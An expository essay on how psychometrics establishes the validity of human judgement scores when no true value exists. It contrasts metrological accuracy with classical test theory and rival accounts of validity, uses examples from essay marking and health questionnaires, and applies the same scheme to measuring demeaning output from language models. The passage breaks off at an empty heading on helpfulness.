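# Validity without ground truth: how psychometrics checks whether a score measures what it is meant to measure

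## What accuracy requires, and which judgements can meet it

Psychometrics is the science of measuring mental attributes, such as reading ability, anxiety or attitudes to work. It developed around tests and questionnaires, but its methods apply whenever a person scores something, as when a teacher grades an essay, a nurse rates a patient's agitation, or an editor picks the better of two summaries. The person who assigns the score is the judge, the essay or patient is the case, and judges who score the same cases form a panel. An attribute that nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or the merit of an essay, is called a construct.

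People who act on such scores want to know whether the scores are right. For most measurements, this is a question of accuracy, or how close the reported value is to the true one. A laboratory can check a thermometer against a better thermometer, but an essay's merit can only be checked against more people's opinions of it. Psychometricians therefore ask whether evidence supports what people take a score to mean. They call this validity, although they disagree about what the word covers. How well validity can substitute for accuracy depends on what accuracy requires, which metrology, the science of measurement, has worked out in some detail.

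### Accuracy in the metrologists' dictionary

The standard dictionary of measurement science is the International Vocabulary of Metrology (VIM), maintained by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology. It calls the quantity someone sets out to measure the measurand, such as the mass of a parcel or the glucose concentration in a blood sample. The third edition (2008, with minor corrections in 2012) defines measurement accuracy as the closeness of agreement between a measured value and a true value of the measurand. Accuracy in this sense therefore requires a measurand defined well enough to have a true value.

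A measurement can miss that value in two ways. Trueness, according to JCGM's *measurement trueness*, is the closeness between the average of an infinite number of repeated measurements and a reference value. Poor trueness means systematic error, which repetition does not remove. Precision is the closeness of repeated measurements to one another, whatever the reference value.

Suppose a technician puts a reference mass of exactly 70 kg on two bathroom scales, four times each. Scale A shows 71.1, 71.0, 71.0 and 70.9 kg, and scale B shows 68.5, 71.5, 69.0 and 71.0 kg. B has better trueness because its readings average 70.0 kg, while A's average 71.0 kg. But A is much more precise, because its readings span only 0.2 kg and B's span 3 kg. The root-mean-square error of a single reading is 1.0 kg for A and about 1.3 kg for B, so A is the better choice for one weighing. B is better if the technician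 averages several weighings.

The technician corrects for A's extra kilogram by calibration, which JCGM defines as having two steps. The technician first puts standards of known value on the instrument and establishes how its indications relate to them, including the uncertainties of both. The technician then uses that relation to turn any later indication into a result. Both steps depend on having the standards. If A shows 71.0 for a 70 kg standard and 51.0 for a 50 kg standard, a later indication of 64.3 becomes a result of 63.3.

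The third edition of the International Vocabulary of Metrology does not treat accuracy as a quantity. It only calls one measurement more accurate than another when its error is smaller. JCGM added an annotation in June 2016 warning that people apply the word to single values, sets of values and instruments, and that no established method assigns a numerical value to accuracy in any of these senses. The "94 per cent accurate" of everyday reports is a different notion, the share of answers that match a key, and it assumes that a key exists.

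The fourth edition will loosen this somewhat. JCGM's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2023), the second committee draft, defines accuracy relative to a reference value, a wider term that covers both true values and the values supplied with, for example, a certified reference material. It also accepts that laboratories often report a procedure's accuracy numerically, as a bias and a standard deviation, and an instrument's as a maximum permissible error. For a single measurement, though, the reference value is still the true value, which nobody knows. The draft conflicts less with the 2016 annotation than it seems to, because the bias describes trueness and the standard deviation describes precision, and neither measures accuracy as a whole. ISO's *Accuracy (trueness and precision) of measurement methods and results* (2023) makes the same division in its title.

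The fourth edition is nearly done. According to JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), the committee agreed in January 2026 to send the final draft to its member organisations for a six-month vote, with only editorial changes possible before publication. ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, the draft on which national standards bodies voted between 21 April and 14 July 2026, keeps the reference-value approach and treats true values as a special case because, according to its introduction, metrologists disagree about how useful the idea of a true value is. BIPM's *JCGM-WG2:VIM* (2026) lists a meeting of the responsible working group for 7 to 11 December 2026. Until the fourth edition is published, the third edition's definition, which includes true value, is the one to cite.

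Metrologists have long had doubts about true values, for reasons that bear on human judgement. They now report a result together with its uncertainty, which describes how widely the values that could reasonably be attributed to the measurand (the quantity being measured) are spread. Kacker (2018), in *True value and uncertainty in measurement*, points out that uncertainty in this sense does not refer to a true value, so it applies equally to a measurand that has a range of true values. Such ranges are common. A sheet of metal is a little thicker in some places than in others, so "the thickness of the sheet" has many correct values unless we specify where to measure. The JCGM calls the uncertainty that comes from such an incomplete definition definitional uncertainty, and a better instrument cannot reduce it. The same limit applies to judging an essay, whose merit is defined much more vaguely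 than the thickness of a sheet.

People disagree about how far vagueness explains the trouble with judgements. Maul, Mari and colleagues, in *The quality of measurement results in terms of the structural features*, begin by noting that a guess also attaches a number to a property, so not every evaluation is a measurement. They argue that the public trusts measurement because people can work out how far to rely on a result, even if the answer is "not very far". They also claim that physical and psychological measurement do not differ in any essential way, and that the main obstacle to psychological measurement is that people define the attributes imprecisely. If that is right, careful definition could make accuracy possible for many judgements. The cases below suggest that it would work for some of them, though with drawbacks.

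### The true score

Classical test theory, the oldest model in psychometrics and still the usual starting point, rests on a short equation:

X = T + E

X is the score that a case receives, and T is its true score, the average score that the same procedure would give that case over endless repetitions. T is different from the VIM's true value, despite the similar name. E is the error, X − T. Because the average of X over the repetitions is T, the average of E is zero for every procedure, even a terrible one. Bach (2023) points out in *Psychometrics in experimental psychology* that a true score defined in this way leaves no room for bias, so the metrologists' notion of trueness may seem surprising from the standpoint of classical psychometrics.

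Suppose a school gives each essay to one randomly chosen teacher, who marks it out of 100. One short, well-argued essay would average 62 over endless draws, so its true score is 62. The exam board's experts, carefully applying its published standard, would give the essay 70, and the teachers mark it lower because they all reward length. Its true score is still 62, and the errors around that score still average zero. At another school, where the teachers like brevity, the same essay might average 71. That would be its true score there, and the errors around it would also average zero.

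Bach calls this an "empiricist" true score, because it depends on the method of measurement. The alternative is a "realist" true score, which exists independently of any particular measurement. Metrologists use the realist kind, and so do some psychometricians. Writing τ for the realist value, one can put the two side by side:

X = τ + (T − τ) + (X − T)

If a teacher at the first school gives the essay 65, then 65 = 70 − 8 + 3. To a metrologist, the −8 is systematic error and the 3 is random error. In classical test theory, only the 3 is error, because the −8 is part of T by definition. Averaging over repetitions of the procedure, or over more teachers from the same staff, will shrink the 3 but will neither reduce the −8 nor reveal it.

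Psychometricians already know this. They treat whether T reflects the intended attribute as a question of validity, which needs evidence from outside the equation. An advantage of this arrangement is that T exists for anything a procedure can score repeatedly, whereas the −8 exists only if there is a τ, and for many judgements it is far from clear that there is one.

### Where the two vocabularies part

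Bach matches precision with reliability and trueness with validity. This works as a first translation between the two vocabularies, but it is wrong in some important ways.

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if someone repeated the measurement. It therefore depends on how much the cases differ as well as on how consistent the judge is. For example, suppose a teacher's marks scatter around each essay's true score with a standard deviation of 2 points, in both a mixed class and a selective one. If the true scores in the mixed class have a standard deviation of 10, reliability is 100 / (100 + 4), or about 0.96. If those in the selective class have a standard deviation of 1, it is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.20, even though the teacher is equally precise in both classes.

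Bach gives an extreme example of this using simulated data. In one simulation, 100 people take part in two learning experiments, everyone learns the same amount, and the measure of learning has a small random error. The measure separates "before" from "after" very clearly. But the correlation between the two experiments, the usual estimate of reliability, is 0.01, because people differ only by random error. A second simulated measure, representing skin conductance, separates before from after much less well, but its reliability is high because people differ consistently in how strongly their bodies express what they have learned. Any consistent difference between people can raise reliability, including differences that nobody meant to measure.

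Trueness and validity correspond even less closely. Researchers often express validity as a correlation with another measure, and a correlation doesn't change when every score shifts by the same amount. If an exam board's reference marks for four scripts are 50, 60, 70 and 80, and a teacher gives them 40, 50, 60 and 70, the correlation is a perfect 1 even though every mark is 10 points too low. The ranking is still correct, but with a pass mark of 55, the candidate who should have received 60 fails.

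Trueness and validity also differ in kind. Trueness requires a reference value, whereas validity, on most accounts, is about what people may conclude from a score, and they can gather evidence on that without a reference value. Bach proposes bringing a reference back in by experiment, checking scores against differences that the experimenter has deliberately produced, but that depends on knowing how to produce them.

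### Which judgements have something to be accurate about

Whether accuracy is available depends on what makes a score correct, and judgement tasks differ a lot on this.

When a radiologist reports a tumour on a scan, the tumour is either there or not, so the report can be accurate in the ordinary sense, and a biopsy may show whether it is. A hospital can check this accuracy only partly. Suppose a clinic reads 1,000 scans, calls 50 suspicious and biopsies only those 50, of which 20 prove malignant. The clinic then knows that 30 of its alarms were false, but not how many tumours its radiologists missed among the other 950, at least until some of those patients come back. The biopsy result is itself a pathologist's reading of tissue under a microscope. When doctors call such a reference a gold standard, they mean that it is correct enough to check other readings against, which is a weaker claim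 than saying it is correct.

Researchers can also build cases whose answers they already know. In *Metrology of human-based measurements*, Pendrill and Petersson discuss tasks in which people judge the number of dots in a cloud. The experimenter knows whether there are nine or ten, so only the person's ability to tell is unknown.

When an examiner marks a translation paper against a published scheme, there is a correct mark because the exam board has decided how marks are awarded, for example that a wrong tense loses two marks. The examiner's accuracy is how close their mark is to the one the scheme prescribes. Physical measurement has similar cases. The Rockwell hardness of a piece of steel is defined as the result of a prescribed indentation test, and JCGM allows a recognised reference procedure to define a measurand.

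The board can check examiners by having senior staff mark a sample of the same scripts and comparing the marks. Where the scheme doesn't cover a clumsy but defensible phrase, the correct mark will be a range, which is definitional uncertainty again. The bigger limitation is that the scheme itself may be a poor guide to who can translate. If so, an examiner who follows it exactly gives fully accurate marks, but their accuracy doesn't make the exam's validity any less doubtful.

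There seems to be no fact about how moving a poem is beyond the responses of the people who read it. If so, there is no true value, accuracy in the VIM's sense is undefined, and nobody can check it. We could define a true value by convention, for example as the average rating, on a seven-point scale, that the subscribers to a certain magazine would give the poem. If a survey of all 1,000 subscribers yields 5.8 and a panel of ten yields 6.4, the panel is out by 0.6. This is a respectable measurement of the subscribers' responses. But the careful definition that Maul and colleagues recommend has a drawback here. It makes the correct score a matter of convention, so a critic who thinks the subscribers sentimental has no reason to change their mind about the poem.

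People trust a scale's pointer because someone has tested the scale with known weights, and nobody has an equivalent standard for poems. The psychologist J. P. Guilford, whom Pendrill and Petersson quote, saw less difference between the two. He observed that people don't see weight either, but infer it from a pointer. He thought that anyone who measures the appreciation of beauty also relies on secondary signs, though their relation to the attribute is messier. Guilford is right that indirectness doesn't disqualify the poem. The appreciation of beauty is also a trait of the reader, and there may well be a fact about it.

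Pendrill and Petersson would like to create reference standards for human judgements, or the nearest equivalent. They concede that traceability, the chain of comparisons that links a reading back to a standard, is in its infancy for such judgements. They treat the person as the measuring instrument and use Georg Rasch's model, in which the logarithm of the odds of success equals the person's ability minus the difficulty of the task. A person whose ability exceeds the difficulty by one unit succeeds about 73 per cent of the time. Once a large and representative group has tried a task, the task's estimated difficulty can serve as a fixed point for calibrating other people, much as a standard weight does for scales. The model can also separate the quality of a product from the leniency of the customer who rates it.

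This would be useful, and it is probably the best available way to deal with some judges being harsher than others. For the poem, though, the fixed point still comes from readers' responses, so it makes ratings comparable across readers without supplying a fact for them to match. Pendrill and Petersson cite Mark Wilson and co-workers, who judged that measurement standards in the social sciences would be of little practical use even in the best case.

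Many important medical scores fit none of these descriptions neatly. A patient's pain is presumably a fact, at least for the patient, so a rating of 7 out of 10 could in principle be wrong. But nobody else has access to that fact and no later test will reveal it, so no one can check whether the rating is accurate.

The people who set standards for health questionnaires have reached much the same view. COSMIN ("consensus-based standards for the selection of health status measurement instruments") consulted 43 specialists in psychology, epidemiology, statistics and clinical medicine through a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see one another's replies between rounds. *The COSMIN checklist for evaluating the methodological quality of studies* (Mokkink, Terwee and colleagues, 2010) reports their conclusion that no gold standard exists for patient-reported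 outcomes, the questionnaires in which patients describe their own health. The panel concluded the same about scores for change over time, and discussed whether its checklist should mention comparison with a gold standard at all. These conclusions rest on expert agreement rather than experiment. Mokkink and colleagues say they chose the method because empirical evidence was scarce, but it is hard to see what experiment could have settled the point.

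The panel made one exception, allowing researchers who shorten a questionnaire to treat the original long version as the gold standard for the short one. The long version is like the exam board's marking scheme. It is the reference because the researchers have decided to reproduce it, so a short version that tracks it closely succeeds even if the long version measures pain or disability poorly.

Researchers often claim more than this exception allows. According to Mokkink and colleagues, they frequently compare a new questionnaire with a widely used one, such as the SF-36 health survey, and wrongly call the established questionnaire a gold standard. The panel instead classed this comparison as evidence about the construct, so researchers have to state in advance how strongly, and in which direction, they expect the two sets of scores to correlate, and then test that prediction.

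## What psychometrics means by validity

COSMIN's advice to predict correlations and then test them belongs to one of several rival accounts of validity. Psychologists have argued about what the word means for about a century, and the accounts differ considerably in how they can help someone who cannot check accuracy.

Suppose a college asks all its new students to write an essay in their first week. Three teachers rate the quality of writing in each essay out of 10, and the average is the student's score. A year later the college finds that the scores correlate 0.45 with first-year grades, 0.50 with the number of words in the essay, and 0.40 with marks on a separate task in which the students revised a badly written paragraph. The college wants to use the scores to send weak writers to tutorials and to award a scholarship. Are the scores valid?

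### Agreement with a criterion

For a long time, validity usually meant a correlation. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, describe how an investigator gives the test, obtains an independent measure of some outcome (the criterion) for the same people, and correlates the two. If the criterion is measured later, the result is predictive validity. If it is measured at about the same time, as when a psychologist compares a questionnaire with a psychiatrist's diagnosis, the result is concurrent validity. On this account, the essay scores have a validity of 0.45 for first-year grades.

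They also have a validity of 0.50 for essay length. J. P. Guilford drew this conclusion in 1946, writing that a test is valid for anything with which it correlates. Borsboom finds this absurd in his Amsterdam doctoral thesis, *Conceptual Issues in Psychological Measurement*. Height and weight correlate about 0.80 in the general population, but bathroom scales do not measure height. A correlation also depends on the sample. When a perfect metre stick is used on rods of various lengths, its readings correlate perfectly with the lengths. There is no correlation among rods of equal length, although the stick works just as well.

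The criterion itself is a worse problem. The college's grades are mostly lecturers' marks on other essays, so anyone who doubts the panel has much the same reasons to doubt the lecturers. The college could check the grades against final degree results, but lecturers award those too. Cronbach and Meehl borrow the phrase "infinite frustration" for trying to relate every criterion to a more ultimate standard.

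Cronbach and Meehl give the example of a psychologist who suspects that patients who count the dots in a figure they are copying are compulsively rigid. The psychologist uses a psychiatrist's ratings of rigidity as the criterion. One patient does not count the dots, but the psychiatrist rates him rigid. The psychiatrist explains that the man was easy-going on the whole, but that he decided on the rating when the man leaned over to straighten a crooked desk blotter. Straightening a blotter is not obviously better evidence of rigidity than counting dots. If several tests and the psychiatrist's ratings all correlate, Cronbach and Meehl say, we should conclude that they share some common factor, and only habit makes us call one of them the criterion.

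Defenders of criteria can answer that the checking has to stop somewhere, and that it is reasonable to stop at the outcome one cares about. For an employer who hires people using a test with wooden blocks, it is enough that the scores predict good work. Anne Anastasi, a prominent writer on testing, went further in 1950 and called any claim that a test measures more than its criterion "pure speculation".

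The employer's argument is sound if the college only wants to forecast grades. The correlation of 0.45 is then all it needs, and it makes no difference whether the teachers responded to argument, spelling or length. Cronbach and Meehl make the same point about a test that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. Nobody needs to ask what the test measures until someone claims that it measures proneness to anxiety. The college made that kind of claim when it called its scores a measure of writing quality. Anastasi would presumably tell the college to stop making it. Cronbach and Meehl reply that inferring an attribute from a pattern of correlations is ordinary induction. They add that counsellors constantly have to predict behaviour in situations for which nobody has a correlation, and that they need some general idea, such as anxiety,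 to make those predictions.

Criterion validity comes closer than any other account of validity to a check on accuracy, because the criterion serves as the reference value. The check is only as good as the criterion, and even with a good criterion, a correlation would not detect a panel that marks everyone two points too low.

### When no criterion will do

Cronbach and Meehl's paper grew out of a committee of the American Psychological Association, which spent 1950 to 1954 deciding what publishers should investigate before they release a test. The committee distinguished four kinds of validity: predictive, concurrent, content and construct. A test has content validity if it properly samples a defined body of material, as a spelling test might sample a word list. Construct validity was the new kind. According to Cronbach and Meehl, it applies whenever people accept no criterion, and no defined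 body of content, as fully adequate to define the quality they want to measure. This is the case for nearly every judgement without an answer key.

The investigator states what the construct should and should not be related to, then checks whether the scores fit those predictions. The old criterion remains as one fallible indicator among several, and researchers can come to trust a new measure more than the criterion they first used to validate it.

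Their example is the thermometer. People first formed the notion of temperature because some things feel hotter than others. At first there was little reason to use a column of mercury to measure hotness, except that it rose when things felt hotter. But observers agreed closely on its readings, samples of the same material melted at almost the same reading, and the pressure of a gas rose with the reading in a nearly straight line. Eventually the kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of particles too small to see, also explained why mercury expands. By then the sense of heat, which had been the criterion, was only a rather poor instrument, and nobody would have adjusted a thermometer to match it.

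Cronbach and Meehl see a parallel in Alfred Binet's intelligence scale. Psychologists first valued it because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. Without that agreement they would have discarded it, as they had reaction time. By 1955, if a child had an IQ of 135 and three teachers complained that he was stupid, psychologists believed the score and looked for whatever else, such as personality or study skills, was holding back his work or distorting the teachers' view of him.

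Binet's scale did come to be trusted over teachers' judgment, but the parallel with the thermometer is limited. Trust in the thermometer rested partly on a theory of what heat is, and intelligence testing has no comparable theory. Borsboom mentions a study that asked a number of theorists to define intelligence, and each gave a slightly different answer.

Cronbach and Meehl wanted construct validation to estimate how much of the variation in scores the construct accounts for, rather than simply declare a test valid. They thought that investigators could usually only set limits on that share. Suppose the college means by quality something independent of length. The correlation of 0.50 with word count then implies that at least 25 per cent of the variation in scores (0.50 squared) has nothing to do with quality. Repairing a paragraph presumably draws on writing quality to some extent, so the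 correlation of 0.40 suggests that quality accounts for at least 16 per cent. The share due to quality therefore lies between 16 and 75 per cent. The lower limit is uncertain, because the essay scores and the repair task may have something else in common, such as spelling. Cronbach and Meehl do the same calculation for an imaginary test of creativity and get 36 to 84 per cent.

These limits are meaningful only to people who share the college's idea of quality. A lecturer who thinks that good writers develop their points at length would not discount the 25 per cent. Cronbach and Meehl accept this. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean overt assault and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence may persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness and the first that it does not.

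Borsboom mainly objects that a set of relations cannot pick out a single construct. Whatever correlates with good grades and well-repaired paragraphs might be writing quality, diligence, or familiarity with academic prose. Theories in physics may be precise enough to leave only one candidate. Cronbach and Meehl called such a system of laws a nomological network, but Borsboom says psychology has "nomological sketchwork".

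They had already conceded much of this. They wrote that we will be able to say what anxiety is when we know all the laws involving it. Their answer is that research makes vague concepts more precise over time, and that a claim gains strength when it leads to very different predictions that succeed. For example, one personality scale was originally used to identify patients diagnosed with psychopathic personality. Hunters who had carelessly shot someone later scored high on it, as did professional actors and nurses whose supervisors called them unafraid of mental patients. It is hard to think of many other traits that all these groups would share. This is a convincing description of how research improves, but the college has to award a scholarship based on three correlations, and diligence could explain all of them.

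Construct validation does not show that a particular student's score of 7 is correct. In Cronbach and Meehl's view, investigators adopt a construct but never demonstrate that it is the right one. Still, validity can lead to accuracy, as it did with the thermometer. Once a measure has enough stable relations with other variables, people can make it the standard and calibrate other instruments against it.

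### Evidence for an interpretation and a use

Cronbach and Meehl also remarked that people validate a principle for drawing inferences from a test, not the test itself. Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, made this idea central. His widely cited 1989 definition treats validity as an overall judgement of how far evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take based on them. Michael Kane later proposed that test users should state each inference that leads from a score to a decision and defend it.

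The profession's official guidance takes a similar line. Three American bodies, for educational research, psychology and educational measurement, have jointly published the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* since 1966, according to NCME's *Testing Standards*. NCME is the National Council on Measurement in Education, the third of them. The latest edition dates from 2014 and has been free to read since 2021. It defines validity as how well theory and evidence back up a particular reading of the scores when people use them for a stated purpose, and it names five sources of evidence:

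- Test content. Do the essay question and the scoring guide cover what the college means by good writing?
- Response processes. Do the students write, and the teachers read, in the way that the interpretation assumes? A teacher who skims and rewards length does not.
- Internal structure. If the teachers gave separate marks for argument and style, would those marks fit together as the college's idea of quality implies?
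- Relations to other variables, such as the correlations with grades, length and paragraph repair.
- Consequences of testing, meaning what happens because the college uses the scores. Theorists dispute whether this belongs to validity at all.

The same scores can therefore be valid for one purpose and not for another. The college has a fair case for using them to offer tutorials. Low scorers tend to do badly at repairing paragraphs, and a student who gets a tutorial by mistake loses a few hours. Its case for using them to award the scholarship is weak. Among the strongest writers, a preference for long essays in the scoring could easily decide who gets the money, and the college has no evidence that it doesn't.

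The definition may soon change. The American Educational Research Association's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* (2024) named the committee in June 2024 that would revise the 2014 edition. The programme for NCME's annual meeting, *Moving Measurement Forward* (2026), lists an April 2026 session where the committee was to explain major proposed changes to the opening chapters, including those on validity, reliability and fairness, and ask members for comments. The programme does not describe the changes, and the 2014 edition remains in use.

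Borsboom thinks this approach misplaces validity. He invents a "number test" in which people write down a number between 70 and 130, and he interprets the scores as measuring no psychological attribute. He finds plenty of support for this interpretation, because the scores correlate with nothing. The interpretation is therefore valid under this approach, even though the test is worthless. A follower of Messick can object that only interpretations of the form "this test measures that attribute" should count. Borsboom answers that calling such an interpretation valid is then just calling it true, and that evidence is our means of finding out whether it is.

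The best reply is that nobody can look up whether such a claim is true. The college has to act on the evidence it has, so a word for the state of that evidence is useful. Borsboom agrees that the evidence matters, but he calls gathering it "validation" and keeps "validity" for the property that validation is meant to detect.

He also argues that some of the virtues Messick combines conflict with one another. Suppose each of the three teachers' ratings correlates 0.4 with later grades. If the college wants to measure one quality, it will prefer teachers who respond to the same thing. When their ratings correlate with one another at, say, 0.8, the panel's average correlates 0.43 with grades. If the college wants to predict grades, it should choose teachers who notice different things. When their ratings correlate only 0.1 with one another, the average correlates 0.63 with grades. The second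 panel predicts grades better but is a worse measure of one quality, and it is unclear what overall degree of validity either panel should get. This is a serious objection to a single overall judgement of validity, but less serious for the *Standards*, which call for a separate judgement about each use.

This account is attractive when there is no answer key. Messick held that some psychological attributes are real and others are not, and that validity applies to both, a position Borsboom finds baffling. On Messick's view, the college can defend its tutorials without settling whether there is any fact about how good an essay is. But well-supported scores may still be wrong, so validity in this sense can justify a decision without showing that the scores are accurate.

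### The attribute has to exist

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, offer a much shorter definition. A test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes. Validity on this definition doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, so a test could be valid before anyone had collected any evidence.

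What this implies for the essay scores depends on what the college means by quality. If it means the student's writing ability, the scores are valid, because students surely differ in that ability and the differences surely affect what the teachers read and hence the ratings. Borsboom denies that validity comes in degrees, so the correlation with length doesn't make the scores less valid.

The college may instead define quality as a total of points for grammar, structure and argument. Borsboom compares such totals to socioeconomic status, which researchers construct from income, education and neighbourhood. He calls this indexing and says it is not measurement. Whether the total has the right components is a question of convention and usefulness, not validity. If quality only means how much readers like an essay, it is an attribute of the readers, and the scores can be valid only as a measure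 of their liking.

Borsboom claims only that differences in intelligence between people cause differences in their scores, which he thinks few people would deny. He accepts the obvious objection that intelligence, or writing ability, is not a thing inside a person that produces a score.

Borsboom's own example of bathroom scales causes more trouble for his definition. Taller people tend to weigh more partly because of their height, so variations in height cause variations in the reading, and the definition makes the scales a valid measure of height. Borsboom could reply, as he says at one point, that a valid test lets the intended attribute through and blocks many others. That would rule out the scales as a measure of height, but tests block unwanted influences to different degrees, so validity would come in degrees after all. Or he could accept that the scales are a valid but very bad measure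 of height, and leave the badness to the literature on reliability and bias, where he puts the question of how well a test measures. This is consistent, but a college would then learn very little from finding out that its scores are valid.

The definition also depends on a theory of measurement. In *Validity and Truth*, Borsboom, van Heerden and Mellenbergh say that an IQ test is valid if it is true that IQ scores measure intelligence, and then show that the answer changes with the meaning of "measure". In classical test theory, one can take the attribute to be the true score. Every test is then perfectly valid for its own true score, even when the scores are essay marks from teachers who favour long essays. Under the strict theory that treats measurement as mapping observed relations onto numbers, most or all psychological tests are invalid. Models that posit an unobserved variable behind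 the scores fall in between. They require scores to rise with that variable and, when it is held fixed, with nothing else, so marks from a panel that favours long essays fail. The paper concludes that the meaning of validity is partly a matter of choice. Borsboom withdrew that conclusion in his thesis, where he requires the attribute to be real and to have causal effects.

If Borsboom is right, validity can't replace accuracy, because it has many of the same requirements. There may be no fact about how moving a poem is, and if so, a score for it can be neither accurate nor valid. A pain rating can be valid even though nobody can check its accuracy, because pain presumably affects the number that patients give.

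### A discovery about the cover sheets

Suppose the college now learns that each essay had a cover sheet naming the student's old school. The teachers were short of time, so they rated the school without reading the essays. Students from famous schools do well in their first year, write longer essays and are better at repairing paragraphs, so all three correlations remain.

Someone who defines validity as prediction of a criterion has nothing to revise, because the scores predict grades as well as before. Cronbach and Meehl would drop the claim that the scores measure writing quality, because a rival construct now explains the same pattern. Under the *Standards*, the college's interpretation had some support last year but no longer does. For Borsboom, the scores were never valid measures of writing, even if people had good reason to believe they were.

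Most people would want Borsboom's verdict here, because the college has discovered a mistake, not merely a change in its evidence. The *Standards* better describe what the college was entitled to say before the discovery. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether "validity" should refer to what is true of the test or to what the evidence supports. The disagreement about attributes that may not exist is substantive. If there is no fact about an essay's quality, a follower of Messick can still collect evidence about what the ratings are good for, while Borsboom thinks there is nothing left to validate.

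### The circle

Cronbach and Meehl check a measure by seeing whether it behaves as a theory predicts. But people usually believe the theory because of earlier studies that used similar measures. The college expects good writers to be good at repairing paragraphs. If it believes this because earlier teachers' essay ratings correlated with skill at repairing paragraphs, then a preference that all teachers share could have shaped both the theory and the ratings now being checked, and the two would agree even if both were wrong.

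Luchetti (2024), in *Epistemic circularity and measurement validity in quantitative psychology*, traces the problem to two questions, what an attribute is and what counts as measuring it. Answering either one seems to require an answer to the other, especially when there is little theory about the attribute. Physics has the same difficulty. To read temperature from the length of a mercury column, we must know how the length varies with temperature, which seems impossible to learn without already measuring temperature.

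The circle also makes failures hard to interpret. Cronbach and Meehl imagine that the orthodox theory of paranoia predicts a certain sign in patients' responses to the Rorschach inkblots, but the sign turns out to be no more common in paranoid patients than in others. The result alone does not show whether the theory is wrong, the inkblots don't measure what the tester thinks, or the study was a bad one.

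Some philosophers of measurement reply that the circle is harmless if we look at how measurement develops over time. On this view, which Luchetti shares and calls coherentist, a rough measure allows people to form a rough theory. The theory suggests a better instrument, which then tests the theory more precisely, and so on. This process doesn't need an unquestionable starting point. Thermometers developed in much this way, and Cronbach and Meehl described the process as lifting ourselves by our bootstraps.

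This works only if results from the measure can count against the theory and the theory can count against the measure. Cronbach and Meehl therefore require anyone who changes the theory to fit conflicting results to test the new version on fresh data. They allow a test developer to privately blame the theory when the test disagrees with it, but say that way "lies delusion" unless the developer goes on to do research with a better theory.

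Luchetti doubts that psychology can rely on the coherentist reply as easily as physics. Two physicists can look at the same mercury column and agree about what they see, but only one person can feel a given sensation, so that person is both the thing measured and part of the instrument. Gustav Fechner faced this problem in the nineteenth century when he tried to measure the strength of sensations. Ernst Weber had found that the smallest difference people notice between two stimuli is a constant fraction of the stimulus. If the fraction is a tenth, someone holding 100 g needs an extra 10 g to notice a difference, and someone holding 1 kg needs an extra 100 g. Fechner counted each just-noticeable step as the same amount of sensation, which gave him a unit. But to check that the steps were equal, he would have needed another way to measure sensation.

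According to Luchetti, Fechner's approach rested on the idealising assumption that people share the same physiology, and it was a successful first step in a longer process. In the 1950s, S. S. Stevens instead asked people to assign numbers directly to how strong a stimulus felt. He got a different law relating sensation to stimulus, and nobody had an independent measure of sensation to show which law was right.

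Essays have one advantage over sensations in that everyone can read the same text. But scientists escaped the circle with thermometers because ice melted and gases expanded in regular ways that didn't depend on anyone's sense of heat, not because people agreed about how hot things felt. Some kinds of writing allow a similar check. If the students write instructions for assembling a bookcase, the college can give the instructions to strangers and count how many succeed. If they write about a summer that changed them, the college can compare the ratings with little besides other readers' opinions. A panel and its theory of good writing could then improve together for years, in the coherentist's sense, while keeping a prejudice that all the readers share.

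## Stating what the score should mean and how it will be used

A prejudice that a whole panel shares is hard to detect, and harder still if nobody has said what the scores are supposed to mean. Before anyone reads an essay, the college can write down a claim that later evidence could contradict, such as "Someone from another department can follow the argument of a high-scoring essay on one reading." It can test this claim by giving some high-scoring essays to its chemists and asking them, after one reading, what the argument was. A claim like "The scores reflect the quality of writing" is less useful because almost any result is compatible with it.

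Bostic (2026), in *Validation Is a Methodology! Guideposts for Assessment Development and Validation*, calls this kind of statement about what a score means an interpretation claim. A use claim is about what to do with the score. The college's use claim might be that students who score below 4 gain more from a tutorial than students who score above 7. The college needs to write down both claims, since it could easily be right about what the scores mean and wrong about who benefits from tutorials.

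### From a loose concept to a score

Most claims start from a word that people use in several ways. Adcock and Collier (2001) distinguish four levels in *Measurement Validity*, a paper for political scientists, who have long argued about how to measure things like democracy. The background concept is everything people might reasonably mean by the word. The systematized concept is the definition that particular researchers adopt. Indicators are the procedures for scoring cases, and scores are the results.

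Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this scheme to generative AI systems, which produce text or images. They separate the observable signs of a concept from the instructions for finding those signs. Adcock and Collier call both of these indicators. Their main example is measuring how much the output of a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, demeans social groups.

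The background concept here covers every social group and every idea of what demeans people. The researchers choose some groups, say women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then define demeaning text, for example as text that has dehumanising or offensive associations or threatens people's sense of security or dignity. Two judges could still read that definition differently, so the researchers look in linguistics and social psychology for patterns that a reader can identify in the text, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. The score is the number of times these patterns occur. A reply that likens women to animals twice and to objects once scores 3.

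The researchers then decide who will do the counting. Linguists know how to spot patterns, members of the groups know what it is like to read such text, and paid online workers are cheap but need more training. Whoever they choose, the researchers have to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, and test them on a few cases to find ambiguities.

Writing out each step helps people locate their disagreements. Someone who thinks three mild comparisons are less demeaning than one vicious one objects to adding up the counts, while someone who finds a comparison the judges overlooked objects to how they applied the guidelines. Wallach and colleagues add that members of the affected groups can argue with a written definition much more easily than with software. As examples of what happens without a precise definition, they give StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used tests of stereotyping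 in language models. The tests came with only a broad definition of a stereotype, so the online workers had to decide for themselves whether, for example, a true generalisation about a group counts.

Adcock and Collier think that validation should take the chosen definition as given and that people should argue about the background concept separately. Otherwise, they say, a score for democracy could be valid under one meaning and invalid under another, with no way to settle the question. Wallach and colleagues would also use evidence to question the definition. I think the separation helps clarity, but it would let a college define good writing as correct spelling and then have valid scores that nobody should use.

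### Two definitions of helpfulness

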